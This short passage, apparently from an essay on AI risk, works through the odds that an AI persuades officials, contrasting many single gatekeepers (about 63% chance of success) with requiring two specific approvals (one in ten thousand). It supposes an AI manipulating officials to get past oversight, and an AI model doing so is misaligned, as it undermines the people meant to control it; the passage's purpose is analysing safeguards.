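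Real officials would presumably be much harder to persuade. But even with a 1% chance of persuading each official, the AI would have a 63% chance of persuading at least one of a hundred. If two particular officials both had to approve, its chance of persuading both would be one in ten thousand.
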